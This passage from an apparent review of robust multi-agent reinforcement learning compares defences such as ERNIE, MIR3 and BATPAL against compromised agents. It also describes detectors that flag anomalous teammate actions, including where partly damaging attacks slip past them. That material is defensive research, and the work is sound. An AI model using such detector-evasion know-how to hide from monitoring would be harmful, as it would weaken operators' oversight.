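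The program tries every alternative action for every agent and keeps the one that changes the estimate most. If $m$ is greater than 1, it repeats the search with that change in place. For four agents with five actions each, one round takes about 20 evaluations. Bukharin and colleagues found that changing one agent's action was enough to make the team more robust.

The penalty is meant to stop the team's decisions from depending too much on any one member. But one agent's action can matter, as when a traffic light turns green at the wrong moment and blocks a junction. A value estimate that varied too little with each agent's action would hide the difference between a good action and a disastrous one. The penalty's weight presumably has to stay low enough for the team to learn which actions are harmful.

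### Traffic lights and particle games

Bukharin and colleagues trained four traffic lights on a two-by-two grid of junctions. Each light made a decision every second and earned a higher reward for shorter queues, less waiting and more cars passing through. They trained the lights under normal conditions, then tested them with different car speeds, traffic flows, road layouts and observation noise. They ran each algorithm five times.

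With QCOMBO, an algorithm that trains individual and team value estimates together, the traffic lights performed poorly after small changes in conditions. ERNIE kept the reward steadier. Across ten random starting points, every method's best runs were about equally good, but the worst runs with ERNIE were much better than the worst runs without it.

For comparison, Bukharin and colleagues trained lights with a penalty for changes caused by random Gaussian noise instead of the worst perturbation. These lights performed well with Gaussian noise in their observations but poorly when car speeds changed. The researchers suggest that a change in speed alters the observations in ways random noise does not reproduce.

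To test the penalty on teammates' actions, they picked a light at random and adversarially changed its action 3% or 5% of the time. Teams without the penalty performed poorly, while teams with it kept a higher reward. This attack is far milder than full control of a team member, which can defeat a team trained for limited attacks. ROMANCE, another team method, was designed for attackers who can alter only a limited number of actions. In a test by Kazari and Dán, a ROMANCE team won 97% of its StarCraft battles without an attack, but only 5% when an attacker controlled one unit throughout. They note that the test is unfair to ROMANCE because the method wasn't designed for such attackers.

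Bukharin and colleagues also used COMA, an algorithm that evaluates each agent's action by comparing it with the agent's alternatives. The table gives average rewards, and values closer to zero are better. The researchers used several copies of the four trained lights for the larger grids.

| Algorithm and test | No penalty | Penalty, ordinary gradient | Penalty, leader-follower gradient |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
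| COMA, training conditions | −94 | −83 | −78 |
| COMA, observation noise of 0.1 | −108 | −85 | −86 |
| COMA, observation noise of 1.0 | −113 | −101 | −102 |
| COMA, cars at 30 m/s | −108 | −92 | −92 |
| COMA, four-by-four grid | −384 | −369 | −394 |
| COMA, six-by-six grid | −331 | −319 | −337 |
| QCOMBO, four-by-four grid | −402 | −221 | −217 |
| QCOMBO, six-by-six grid | −321 | −213 | −153 |

With the ordinary gradient, the penalty helped in every row. The leader-follower gradient gave a large further gain only with QCOMBO on the six-by-six grid. With COMA, it made no real difference under noise or at a different speed, and on the larger grids the lights did slightly worse than with no penalty. The evidence for smoothing each agent is therefore better than that for the leader-follower form.

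The researchers also tested ERNIE in simple particle games, in which agents move on a plane to reach landmarks, catch another agent or guide one another. They compared it with MADDPG, a version of DDPG for teams, and with M3DDPG, which trains each agent as if all the others would act against it. As observation noise increased, ERNIE did as well as MADDPG or better in every game. M3DDPG also gave some protection against noise, although its designers built it to resist harmful actions. These tests used noise rather than an attacker that plans over an episode, so they don't show how ERNIE would perform against the learned attacks that broke smooth single-agent policies.

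### A recipe for path-finding teams

Training each agent on attacked observations as well as penalising abrupt changes may protect it better. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) tries this combination on four robots that have to reach separate goals on an eight-by-eight grid without colliding. Each robot sees a five-by-five window with three layers showing obstacles, other robots and a hint towards its goal. All four use the same neural network, so they share any weakness. If a false obstacle makes one robot turn into another's path, both can get stuck and block the rest.

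The training works like this:

1. Train an ordinary policy with PPO and freeze a copy of it.
2. Continue training, but replace about 30% of the observations in each batch with attacked ones computed against the frozen copy.
3. Penalise changes in the policy's output under random noise, and gradually add Zhang and colleagues' penalty for the worst perturbation.
4. Test the policy on attacked episodes at regular intervals and keep the version that does best.
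5. Fine-tune that version so that it picks the same action more consistently when Gaussian noise is added to an observation. This step uses a training loss called MACER.

Ahmed calls the first four steps Adv-PPO. The attacks come from a frozen copy because early experiments with attacks on the current policy failed. Within a few iterations, the policy lost nearly all its randomness and stopped exploring.

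The table shows the percentage of robots that reached their goals within 64 steps. The 21 attack settings included single-step and repeated gradient attacks, random noise and missing sensor channels. The last two columns show a separate test, in which Ahmed ran ten-step gradient attacks from five random starting points and kept the lowest success rate.

| Training | No attack | Average of 21 settings | Worst of 21 settings | Repeated attack, ε = 0.2 | Repeated attack, ε = 0.3 |
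|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary PPO | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 | 72.5 | 42.5 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 | 79.2 | 68.3 |
| Adv-PPO with MACER | 95.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 82.5 | 75.8 |

Both hardened policies did better under every measure of attack and lost almost no performance without one. The order of the steps mattered, because when Ahmed applied MACER afterwards, by training a copy to imitate the finished Adv-PPO policy, the success rate without an attack fell to 57.5%. The copy reached situations that the original had never encountered, so the copy's training had not covered them.

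The worst-case figures may overstate how robust the policies are. According to Ahmed, a single gradient step with a budget of 0.2 reduced the ordinary policy's success to 2.5%, but the stronger repeated attack, with the same budget and five starting points, left it at 72.5%. The repeated attack must have missed much more damaging perturbations. One possible reason is that both attacks are designed to change a robot's action regardless of the consequences, and a changed action may only delay the robot by one step. An attacker who tries to block the whole team might also reduce the hardened policies' success to well below 77.5%.

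Ahmed does not claim to have found the true worst case. The tests cover only one small grid size and one team size, and all the fine-tuning runs started from a single Adv-PPO policy.

### Training teammates not to overreact

If the attacker may instead take over a robot's movements, the designer has to prepare its teammates without knowing which robot will be compromised. A team of ten has 1,023 possible combinations of one or more compromised members. Training against each combination takes too long, and training as if every robot were compromised can make agents so cautious that they no longer cooperate.

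*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) presents MIR3, a method that trains the team without any adversary. A compromised robot affects its teammates through what they observe, so the method limits how much their actions depend on what they have observed. The measure is mutual information:

$$I(h;a)=\mathbb E_h\Big[D_{KL}\big(\pi(a\mid h)\,\|\,p(a)\big)\Big]$$

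Here $h$ is the agents' history of observations and actions, $a$ is their joint action, and $p(a)$ is how often they take that action overall. If a unit attacks in half of all situations and retreats in the other half, and its history fully determines which, the mutual information is one bit. If it attacks with probability 0.9 in half of the situations and 0.1 in the rest, the mutual information falls to about 0.53 bits. If it always attacks, the mutual information is zero.

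MIR3 subtracts this quantity from the reward, so that training maximises

$$\sum_t\mathbb E\big[r_t-\lambda I(h_t;a_t)\big]$$

The exact mutual information is too hard to compute, so the program uses an estimate of its upper bound. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, the sum above is a lower bound on a measure that combines the team's performance without an attack and its worst-case performance averaged over all combinations of compromised agents. The proof reweights unattacked episodes to estimate performance under attack, so training needs no adversary. The inequality does not limit how far the bound can fall below the true performance, so it does not guarantee that a team will keep any particular share of its reward.

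The penalty pulls each policy towards the actions the team uses most often, such as advancing on the enemy and attacking, rather than towards random ones. Those actions tend to be useful even when a teammate fails. But if $\lambda$ is too high, agents ignore what they observe and can't do the task. In one StarCraft test, performance collapsed both with and without an attack when $\lambda$ exceeded 0.0005.

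They tested MIR3 on six StarCraft tasks, with MADDPG and QMIX as the underlying algorithms. The tasks became unwinnable once an attacker controlled one unit, so they gave the team extra units. In a typical task, four marines faced three enemies and one of the four was compromised. After training each team, they froze its policies and trained a new attacker to minimise the reward.

MIR3 protected teams better than all the rival methods, including ERNIE and M3DDPG, which often failed against these newly trained attackers. It also did better when two units were compromised. The researchers report that ordinary MADDPG units followed the compromised marine forward without shooting and died. Units hardened by other methods usually didn't follow it, but they no longer concentrated their fire on one enemy at a time, as MIR3 units still did.

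Protection was generally weaker with QMIX, even with MIR3. The researchers suspect this is because QMIX assumes that every agent contributes positively to the team, which a compromised agent does not. If so, the learning algorithm limits how much protection an added penalty can provide.

The researchers then tested the methods on a swarm of ten small wheeled robots that had to gather in one place. They trained both the defenders and the adversary in simulation and transferred the policies to real robots in an arena two metres square. MIR3 earned 14.29% more reward on average than the best rival method. The robots trained with ordinary MADDPG failed to gather, while with the other methods the adversary misled one or more robots. Because the adversary learned in simulation, it may not have been the most damaging one for the real robots.

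MIR3 took only 3% to 17% more training time than the algorithms without a defence. The researchers say its main limitation is that training against an explicit adversary may work better when the team can be attacked in only one or a few ways.

### Agents that form beliefs about their teammates

A team trained with MIR3 relies less on its members at all times, even when all are trustworthy. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead let agents cooperate fully until they have reason to suspect a teammate, in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*. "Byzantine" is an engineering term for a component that may fail in any way, including by deceiving the others. According to Kazari and Dán, these agents maintain beliefs about which teammates are compromised and adapt their behaviour during an episode.

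Suppose an agent starts with a 20% belief that a teammate is compromised. The teammate retreats for no obvious reason, which a loyal unit would do 5% of the time and a compromised one 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the belief rises to

$$\frac{0.2\times0.6}{0.2\times0.6+0.8\times0.05}=75\%$$

The agent might stop relying on that teammate to cover it. If the teammate then behaves normally for a while, the belief falls again and cooperation can resume.

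Li and colleagues trained against an adversary that always tries to minimise the team's reward. A compromised agent may have another aim, such as protecting one enemy unit or avoiding notice, or it may be broken. Kazari and Dán argue that training against the worst case is therefore unreliable.

One reason is that the best policy against the worst attacker can be a poor response to a milder one. Suppose a team can rely on a doubtful member or do without it. Relying on it earns 0 against the worst attacker and 8 against a minor fault, while doing without it earns 5 in both cases. A max-min team always does without it, so it earns 3 less than it could when the fault is minor. Kazari and Dán also object that training can settle in a local equilibrium before it finds the best defence, as in Vinitsky and colleagues' wind example. Their third objection is that the team can overfit to the training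 adversary and, against a different one, earn less than the minimum reward that the max-min objective is supposed to guarantee.

### Sorting attacks by severity

Kazari and Dán designed BATPAL (Bayesian type-partitioned adversarial learning) to prepare a team for attackers with different aims. There are infinitely many possible aims, and teammates can't observe them directly, only how much harm an attack does. Kazari and Dán therefore classify attacks by how much they lower the return of a reference team trained without attacks.

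Let $V_{\max}$ be the reference team's return when nobody attacks it, and $V_{\min}$ its return when the victim does as much damage as possible. If an attack $\rho$ lowers the return to $V(\rho)$, its severity is

$$\eta(\rho)=\frac{V_{\max}-V(\rho)}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}$$

An attack's severity is 0 if it does no damage and 1 if it is the worst attack. The method divides this range into $K$ equal classes, so class $k$ contains attacks with severity above $(k-1)/K$ and up to $k/K$. For each class, it trains an adversary to do as much damage as it can to the current team while staying within that class.

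The training compares two sets of episodes for each adversary. Episodes against the team in training measure how much damage the adversary does, and episodes against the reference team measure its severity. A penalty that grows sharply near the edges of the class helps keep the adversary inside it. If the adversary does leave, the next update pushes it back. The team trains against all $K$ adversaries and also without any adversary.

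Kazari and Dán prove a limit on regret, which is how much less a team earns than the best possible response to the same attack would. If a team trains for the worst attack in class $k$, its regret against any attack in that class is at most

$$\frac{k\,(V_{\max}-V_{\min})}{K}$$

The theorem assumes that the agents observe the full state. On the map 2s3z, Kazari and Dán used $V_{\max}=15.3$ and $V_{\min}=4$, a difference of 11.3. With $K=4$, the classes are:

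| Class | Severity | Reference team's return under attack | Limit on regret |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Up to 25% | 12.48 to 15.30 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 25–50% | 9.65 to 12.48 | 5.65 |
| 3 | 50–75% | 6.83 to 9.65 | 8.48 |
| 4 | 75–100% | 4.00 to 6.83 | 11.30 |

With a single class, the limit is 11.3 for every attack. With four classes, it falls to 2.83 for the mildest attacks but stays at 11.3 for the most severe ones.

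The limit is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because the reference team already satisfies it without any hardening. By definition, no attack in class 1 can push that team's return below about 12.48, and no team can earn more than 15.3, so the reference team's regret is at most 2.83. The same reasoning applies to every class. The theorem therefore shows that preparing for a mild class need not leave a team far from its best response, whereas preparing only for the worst attack might, but it does not show that BATPAL improves on ordinary training. The limit is also restricted to a team trained for one particular class, whereas a deployed team has to work out which class it is facing.

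### How BATPAL teams perform

In BATPAL, a recurrent neural network reads an agent's history and forms a belief about which teammate is compromised, if any, and how severe the attack is. With five agents and four severity classes, the network distinguishes between 21 possibilities, including that no agent is compromised. It is trained on episodes for which the right answer is known. Each agent's policy receives the belief along with the agent's observations.

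Kazari and Dán compared BATPAL with Li and colleagues' method, a version of Vinitsky and colleagues' adversarial populations adapted for teams, and Gen-Maxmin, in which the training adversary acts harmfully only half the time. They also trained a separate team for each attack to show what defenders could achieve if they knew the attack in advance. The table gives win rates on 2s3z, averaged over 50 episodes for each possible victim.

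| Attack | BATPAL | Li and colleagues | Gen-Maxmin | Population | Ordinary MAPPO | Trained for this attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| BATPAL adversary, class 1 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| BATPAL adversary, class 2 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| BATPAL adversary, class 3 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
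| BATPAL adversary, class 4 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Li and colleagues' adversary | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Gen-Maxmin adversary | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Population adversary | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| New, minimises reward | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| New, partly hides | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
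| New, hides more | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.90 |

BATPAL's lowest win rate was 0.38, while every other method fell to 0.20 or below against at least one attack. It did better against its own class 4 adversary than against class 2. This may be because a severe attack makes the victim's behaviour more obvious, so its teammates can respond more easily.

None of the hardened teams had faced any of the three new attackers before. Two of these attackers balanced damage to the team against the risk of looking abnormal. The next table shows average results against the three attackers in four environments. In foraging, five agents collect food together, and in spread, three agents move to separate landmarks. Kazari and Dán rescaled the rewards in these two environments to run from 0 to 1. MMM is a StarCraft battle with a team of ten.

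| Environment | BATPAL | Li and colleagues | Gen-Maxmin | Population | Ordinary MAPPO | Trained for this attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Foraging | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Spread | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 2s3z | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| MMM | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.91 |

BATPAL had the best average in all four environments and came fairly close to the specially trained teams in every one except 2s3z. In spread, two of the other hardened teams did worse than the ordinary team, so training against an adversary can make a team less robust to attackers it did not face in training.

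In Kazari and Dán's figures, BATPAL beat the other methods in seven of the twelve comparisons, across the four environments, that used the adversaries those methods had trained with. This is a less clear advantage than they claim in the text, where they write that BATPAL almost always did better. BATPAL protects against a wider range of attacks, but a team that trains for one particular attack can still be better prepared for it.

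BATPAL's results on two further StarCraft maps were mixed. On 1c3s5z, it won at least 87% of its battles under every attack, while the other methods' lowest win rates ranged from 35% to 64%. On 11m, its lowest win rate was 29%, compared with 40% for the population and 39% for Li and colleagues' method.

The number of classes can greatly affect BATPAL's win rate. Against the new attacker that minimises reward on 2s3z, BATPAL won 16% of its battles with three classes, 72% with four and 79% with five. The improvement was much smaller in the other environments. In a separate test on MMM, Kazari and Dán trained the team for attacks on three of its ten members. With two units compromised, BATPAL won 32% of its battles against a reward-minimising attacker, compared with 24% for the population and 6% for Gen-Maxmin. With three compromised, no method won any battles.

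### Beliefs as a partial form of detection

Kazari and Dán tested how much the beliefs contributed by training teams without them. On 2s3z, the win rate against the new reward-minimising attacker fell from 72% to 33%. The agents evidently needed a way to recognise which kind of adversary they were facing, as well as varied adversaries to train against.

Giving the team the true victim and severity class did not improve its results, and it won only 34% of its battles against the same attacker. Kazari and Dán's explanation is that severity does not fully describe an attack, since two attackers can do equal damage in different ways. A learned belief may help because it can represent uncertainty between several possibilities, while a definite label may lead the team to respond as if it were facing the adversary from training.

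These beliefs are a partial, internal form of detection, and come close to the situational awareness that Kazari and colleagues found missing from hardened systems. But BATPAL passes them only to the agents' policies and raises no alarm for an operator. Kazari and Dán also judge it by the team's reward, not by how often it identifies the right agent or suspects a loyal one. The network needs labelled examples of attacks, unlike the external detectors that Kazari and colleagues built for teams.

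## The case for detection

The agents in a BATPAL team keep their beliefs internal, and some hardened teams form no such beliefs. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) studies a team in which a fixed group of compromised agents can see everyone's planned actions and replace their own. A central policy learns to earn a high reward despite this interference, without identifying the compromised agents. The system's operator might therefore see good results for as long as it runs and never learn that some agents are compromised.

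Kazari and colleagues object to this lack of situational awareness. They add that detection can itself make a team more robust if the other agents adjust their policies in time.

Hardening reduces the reward a team loses in each episode of an attack, but detection can end the attack sooner. Suppose a hardened team keeps 90% of its reward with one member compromised. Over 1,000 episodes, it loses the equivalent of 100 normal episodes' reward. If an operator identifies the compromised member during the first episode and replaces it before the second, the team loses a tenth of one episode's reward.

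A team's shared reward can't show which agent is affected, and separate rewards aren't conclusive either. Murimi (2026) points out in *BARD-MARL* that one traffic light in a network may earn a low reward because of congestion that began at another junction. Murimi therefore treats finding the unreliable agent as a separate problem from coordinating the team or making it robust.

Some evidence suggests that knowing about an attack helps. *Know Your Enemy* (Curley et al., 2023) classified behaviour as adversarial or normal at every step of an episode. Reacting to these classifications raised the win rate against adversarial opponents by about 17%.

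### Detectors for a single agent

Early detectors protected one agent against forged observations. A forged frame has to look like the real one but make the agent act differently, so one test is to compare the agent's action with what it would have done on the frame it should have received. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, do this in four steps:

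1. A second network predicts the current frame from earlier frames and the actions the agent took.
2. The policy computes its action probabilities twice, for the frame it received and for the predicted one.
3. The detector adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities and raises an alarm if the sum is above a threshold.
4. After an alarm, the agent acts on the predicted frame.

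Suppose a Pong agent gives "up", "stay" and "down" probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on the predicted frame, but 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 on the frame it received. The absolute differences sum to 1.4 out of a possible 2, which is strong evidence of a forgery if the predicted frame is accurate.

The earlier frames may be forged too. Lin and colleagues expected this to matter little, because the attacker designs the forgeries to fool the policy, not the predictor. Their expectation depends on the attacker not knowing about the detector, which they assumed throughout.

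Lin and colleagues trained a predictor for each of five Atari games on a million frames of unattacked play, then attacked half of the frames with a budget of 0.003. They counted only attacks that changed the agent's action, since including failed attempts could make a detector look better than it was. Their method compared favourably with three detectors from image classification, which examine one frame at a time. Agents that acted on the predicted frame also kept playing well when the attacker altered a large share of frames, whereas agents that responded to an alarm with a random action did not.

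The method depends on accurate predictions. In Pong, a more accurate predictor made a better detector. Atari frames, however, are much easier to predict than street scenes. The researchers considered the method suitable for games and controlled indoor robots, but not yet for unconstrained physical settings.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, need no second network. They turned to detection because it may be impossible to make a neural network completely robust, and because earlier work had found that adversarial training can harm an agent's ability to generalize. Their test looks at the shape of the policy's loss around the observation. Let $a^*$ be the agent's top action on the observation $s$. The cost is $J(s)=-\log\pi(a^*\mid s)$, which is low when the agent is confident. Holding $a^*$ fixed,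 the detector takes a small step $\eta$, based on the signs of the gradient, and computes

$$\mathcal L(s)=J(s+\eta)-\big[J(s)+\nabla J(s)\cdot\eta\big]$$

The bracket is the cost that a straight line would predict after the step, so $\mathcal L$ is the real cost minus that prediction. If the line predicts a rise from 0.30 to 0.50 and the cost reaches only 0.42, then $\mathcal L$ is −0.08. In the experiments, normal observations typically had negative values, while forged ones had higher values.

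This happens because an attacker adjusts the observation, searching near the real one for a point where the cost of the wrong action is low. If the search has reached a local minimum, the cost can't bend sharply downwards in any direction, because the attacker could then improve the forged observation by moving that way. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights over all the states it visits, so this restriction doesn't apply to normal observations. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen prove the restriction on curvature for an attacker who minimizes the cost plus a penalty for distance from the real observation. If the curvature of the penalty is at most $c$, the curvature of the cost at the forged observation is at least $-c$. Real attacks often stop short of a minimum or optimize something else, so the theorem suggests why the test should work but doesn't guarantee detection.

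To calibrate the test, the operator runs the agent without attacks and records the mean and standard deviation of $\mathcal L$. The detector then flags any observation whose $\mathcal L$ is more than a set number of standard deviations from that mean. Each check takes one gradient computation and two evaluations of the policy.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of normal observations. In each of seven Atari games, the detector caught at least 99.4% of observations altered by a single-step gradient attack. It caught between 71.3% and 98.8% of those altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small perturbation that still changes the action, and between 68.7% and 94.3% of those altered by a variant that concentrates the change on fewer pixels. These rates are for single observations, so they aren't comparable with detection rates for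 whole episodes.

### When the attacker controls the actions

Neither test helps if the attacker replaces the actions instead of the observations. The frames are genuine and the policy responds to them normally, but the attacker changes the motor command afterwards, so the victim's own check can't detect the change. An attacker with that much control might also be able to suppress any alarm the victim raises.

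Kazari and colleagues therefore have the other agents do the monitoring. Teammates can detect either attack only through the victim's behaviour, so it makes no difference to them whether the attacker forged the victim's observations or replaced its actions.

More simply, each agent could look for anomalies in its own observations, since a misbehaving teammate should eventually disturb them. In 2025, Kazari and colleagues tested this by adapting a single-agent detector that flags observations unlike those seen in normal operation. The simulated test tasks were Multiwalker, in which five two-legged robots carry a package together, and Tag, in which three agents chase a fourth. Against an attacker trained to minimise the team's reward, the detector's AUC was 0.61 in Multiwalker and 0.55 in Tag. Against random actions it was 0.5, no better than chance. Even an accurate version would not have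 identified which agent was responsible.

### Predicting what a teammate will do

The 2023 detector instead tests each teammate's actions directly. Kazari and colleagues first train the team and freeze its policies. Then, for each agent, they train one recurrent network per teammate on 20,000 unattacked episodes to predict that teammate's next action from the agent's own observations.

During deployment, agent $i$ monitors agent $j$ as follows:

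1. It computes the probability $p(a)$ of every action that $j$ might take next.
2. It sees which action $a_j$ agent $j$ takes and computes the score $z=\log\big(p(a_j)/\max_a p(a)\big)$.
3. It averages the scores over the last $k$ steps and raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold.

Suppose the network predicts that a StarCraft unit will advance with probability 0.6, attack with probability 0.3 and retreat with probability 0.1. Advancing scores 0, attacking −0.69 and retreating −1.79. If these probabilities are accurate, a normal unit averages about −0.39, while a unit that an attacker always forces to retreat averages −1.79.

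Dividing by the highest probability accounts for how confident the prediction is. If the network gives every action the same probability, every action scores 0 and that step provides no information to the monitor. The expected actions change with every new situation, whereas a standard goodness-of-fit test would compare the actions with one fixed distribution.

The researchers tested the detector on two StarCraft maps, on Tag and on foraging, with 400 episodes for each of two attacks. The first attack replaced the victim's actions to minimise the team's reward, and the second was the two-step observation attack that Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues published in 2020. An alarm from any agent other than the victim counted as detection. The table gives the AUC.

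| Attack | StarCraft 2s3z | StarCraft MMM | Tag | Foraging |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Replaced actions | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.979 |
| Forged observations | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.960 | 0.873 |

Detection was also quick on MMM, where an episode can last 150 steps. Detecting either attack took fewer than ten steps on average, with almost no false alarms. In Tag, detection took up a larger share of the 25-step episodes. StarCraft units have more than ten possible actions, and the network assigns some of them very low probabilities, so a harmful action tends to stand out. Agents in Tag have only five actions, and in the first few steps the network assigns them almost equal probabilities.

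In these tests, the detector averaged over the whole episode so far, which makes it slow to detect an attack that starts late. With an alarm threshold of −0.8 in the example above, the average falls below the threshold immediately if the forced retreats begin at the first step, but takes 21 steps to do so if they begin after 50 normal steps. On MMM, detection times rose to at most about 20 steps when the attack started at a random point in the first half of the episode.

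A short window doesn't solve the problem. A few unusual but innocent actions can pull a short average down, so the operator has to lower the threshold to avoid false alarms. Kazari and colleagues found that this made detection slower as well.

### Continuous actions and cumulative evidence

A robot's joint command can take any value in a range, so a network can't list a probability for each one. Dividing every action dimension into three intervals would give a nine-dimensional action $3^9$, or 19,683, combinations. The 2025 detector by Kazari and colleagues needs only 54 outputs for the same case. It predicts a multivariate normal distribution, which consists of a mean $\mu$ for each dimension and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the dimensions vary together. The score has the same definition as before and becomes

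$$z=-\tfrac12(a-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)$$

An action equal to the predicted mean scores 0, and the score falls as the action moves away from the mean. It falls more slowly in directions where the prediction is more uncertain.

If the prediction is correct and the action has $d$ dimensions, the quadratic expression is a sum of $d$ squared standard normal variables. Such a sum has mean $d$ and variance $2d$, so the score has mean $m=-d/2$ and variance $\sigma^2=d/2$. These values stay the same throughout the episode, however much the predicted action changes. Detecting an attack is then a matter of noticing that the mean of a sequence has shifted, a problem for which statisticians have used the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, since the 1950s. The monitor keeps a running total:

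$$c_t=\max\Big\{0,\;c_{t-1}+\frac{m-z_t}{\sigma}-w\Big\}$$

At each step, the monitor adds to a running total the number of standard deviations by which the score was below its mean, then subtracts a constant $w$. During normal behaviour the additions average zero, so the subtraction keeps pulling the total back towards zero. The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

A Multiwalker robot has four action dimensions, so its score has mean −2 and standard deviation $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. Take $w=0.5$ and an illustrative threshold of 10, and suppose an attacker's actions score −6 at every step. Each one adds

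$$\frac{-2-(-6)}{\sqrt2}-0.5\approx2.33$$

After four steps the total is about 9.3, and at the fifth it reaches 11.6 and triggers the alarm. A single score of −6 is not very unusual. If the four components are independent, it could mean that each was about 1.7 standard deviations from its predicted value, and a normal robot would score that low in roughly 1.7% of steps. If average scores followed, the total would return to zero within five steps. The total never falls below zero, so a long period of normal behaviour can't delay the alarm as it would if the detector averaged the scores.

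Kazari and colleagues keep a second total with the sign reversed, to catch behaviour that fits the prediction too well. An attacker who always chose the predicted mean would score 0 every time, whereas a normal robot's scores vary.

CUSUM is optimal when successive scores are independent. They aren't independent here, so the researchers justify using it by its results. Against random actions in Multiwalker, its AUC was 0.995, compared with 0.68 for a version that averaged over a window.

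Kazari and colleagues also checked the assumption of a normal distribution by comparing average scores in unattacked episodes with the theory, and found −2.010 in Multiwalker, where the theory gives −2. This is weak evidence of normality, because any distribution with the predicted mean and covariance gives an average score of $-d/2$. For example, if a teammate always steers one unit left or right to pass a post, the best normal fit is centred on straight ahead with a standard deviation of 1, and the average score is −0.5, as the theory predicts. Yet driving straight into the post gets the best possible score. Only the second total could detect this, and it would take 49 steps with the settings above. They acknowledge that a single normal distribution can fit badly when a teammate has several distinct options, and suggest that a centralized detector may then be needed.

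### How well the continuous detector works

Kazari and colleagues tested three attacks that don't account for the detector. The first attacker learned to minimise the team's reward, the second chose random actions, and the third shifted each intended action slightly in the direction that lowered the victim's value estimate. Besides Multiwalker and Tag, they used World Comm, in which four agents chase a fifth that can hide in forests, and Pistonball, in which ten pistons move a ball across the screen. Each cell gives the team's average reward per episode, with the detector's AUC in brackets.

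| Environment | No attack | Trained attacker | Random actions | Gradient step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Multiwalker | −12.7 | −107.6 (0.996) | −75.6 (0.995) | −42.7 (0.674) |
| Tag | 101.8 | 64.9 (0.993) | 68.1 (0.843) | 90.4 (0.653) |
| World Comm | 37.6 | 26.7 (0.995) | 30.4 (0.677) | 34.7 (0.884) |
| Pistonball | 228.6 | 83.1 (0.999) | 202.1 (0.997) | 215.1 (0.581) |

The detector caught the most damaging attack almost perfectly in every environment. It did worst against the gradient attack in Pistonball, with an AUC of 0.581, but that attack reduced the team's reward by only 6%.

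More damaging attacks are easier to detect on the whole, but there are exceptions that an operator would care about. Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very limited impact can stay even partially hidden, but their own figures don't fully support this. In World Comm, random actions reduced the team's reward by 19%, two thirds of the damage done by the trained attacker, and were detected with an AUC of only 0.677. In Multiwalker, the gradient attack did about a third as much damage as the trained attacker and was detected with an AUC of 0.674.

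The 2023 method, with each action dimension divided into intervals, did better in some of these weak cases. Its AUC against the gradient attack in Tag was 0.858. A small shift can move an action into a different interval, which the 2023 method treats as a different action and the newer method treats as only a minor deviation. Against the trained attacker in Pistonball, however, the 2023 method had an AUC of only 0.758.

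The detector also depends on a good choice of $w$. Against random actions in Multiwalker, the AUC was 0.85 with $w=0$, 0.99 with $w=0.5$ and 0.55 with $w=1$. The predictors learn only from normal behaviour, but an operator with no attacks to test against might easily choose a bad $w$. When Kazari and colleagues ignored the covariances between action dimensions, the AUC for the same attack fell from 0.99 to 0.73.

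The most damaging attacks took fewer than five steps on average to detect, at a very low false positive rate. This average covers only episodes in which the detector raised an alarm. The 2023 averages also include missed attacks, with each counted as lasting until the end of the episode, so the two sets of averages aren't comparable.

Other tests suggested that detection could work on larger teams. With two compromised agents in Multiwalker or Pistonball, the AUC for detecting both was at least 0.983. Similar agents can also share one predictor per potential victim, which reduces the number of networks for a team of ten from 90 to 10. Sharing made little difference to accuracy.

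### Finding the right agent

An alarm is most useful if it identifies the right agent. The AUC measures how well the detector separates attacked from unattacked episodes, but it doesn't measure how often a monitor would wrongly flag an uncompromised teammate that reacted oddly to the attack, for example by swerving to avoid the victim.

Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, studied this problem with an attacker that forces one agent to take its worst action. They applied Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's curvature test to every agent's own policy and treated the first agent flagged as the suspect. In one episode, the attacker controlled agent 3 from step 5 to step 8, but the first alarm, at step 7, was for agent 1, because agent 1 was reacting to the disturbance and its policy was more sensitive.

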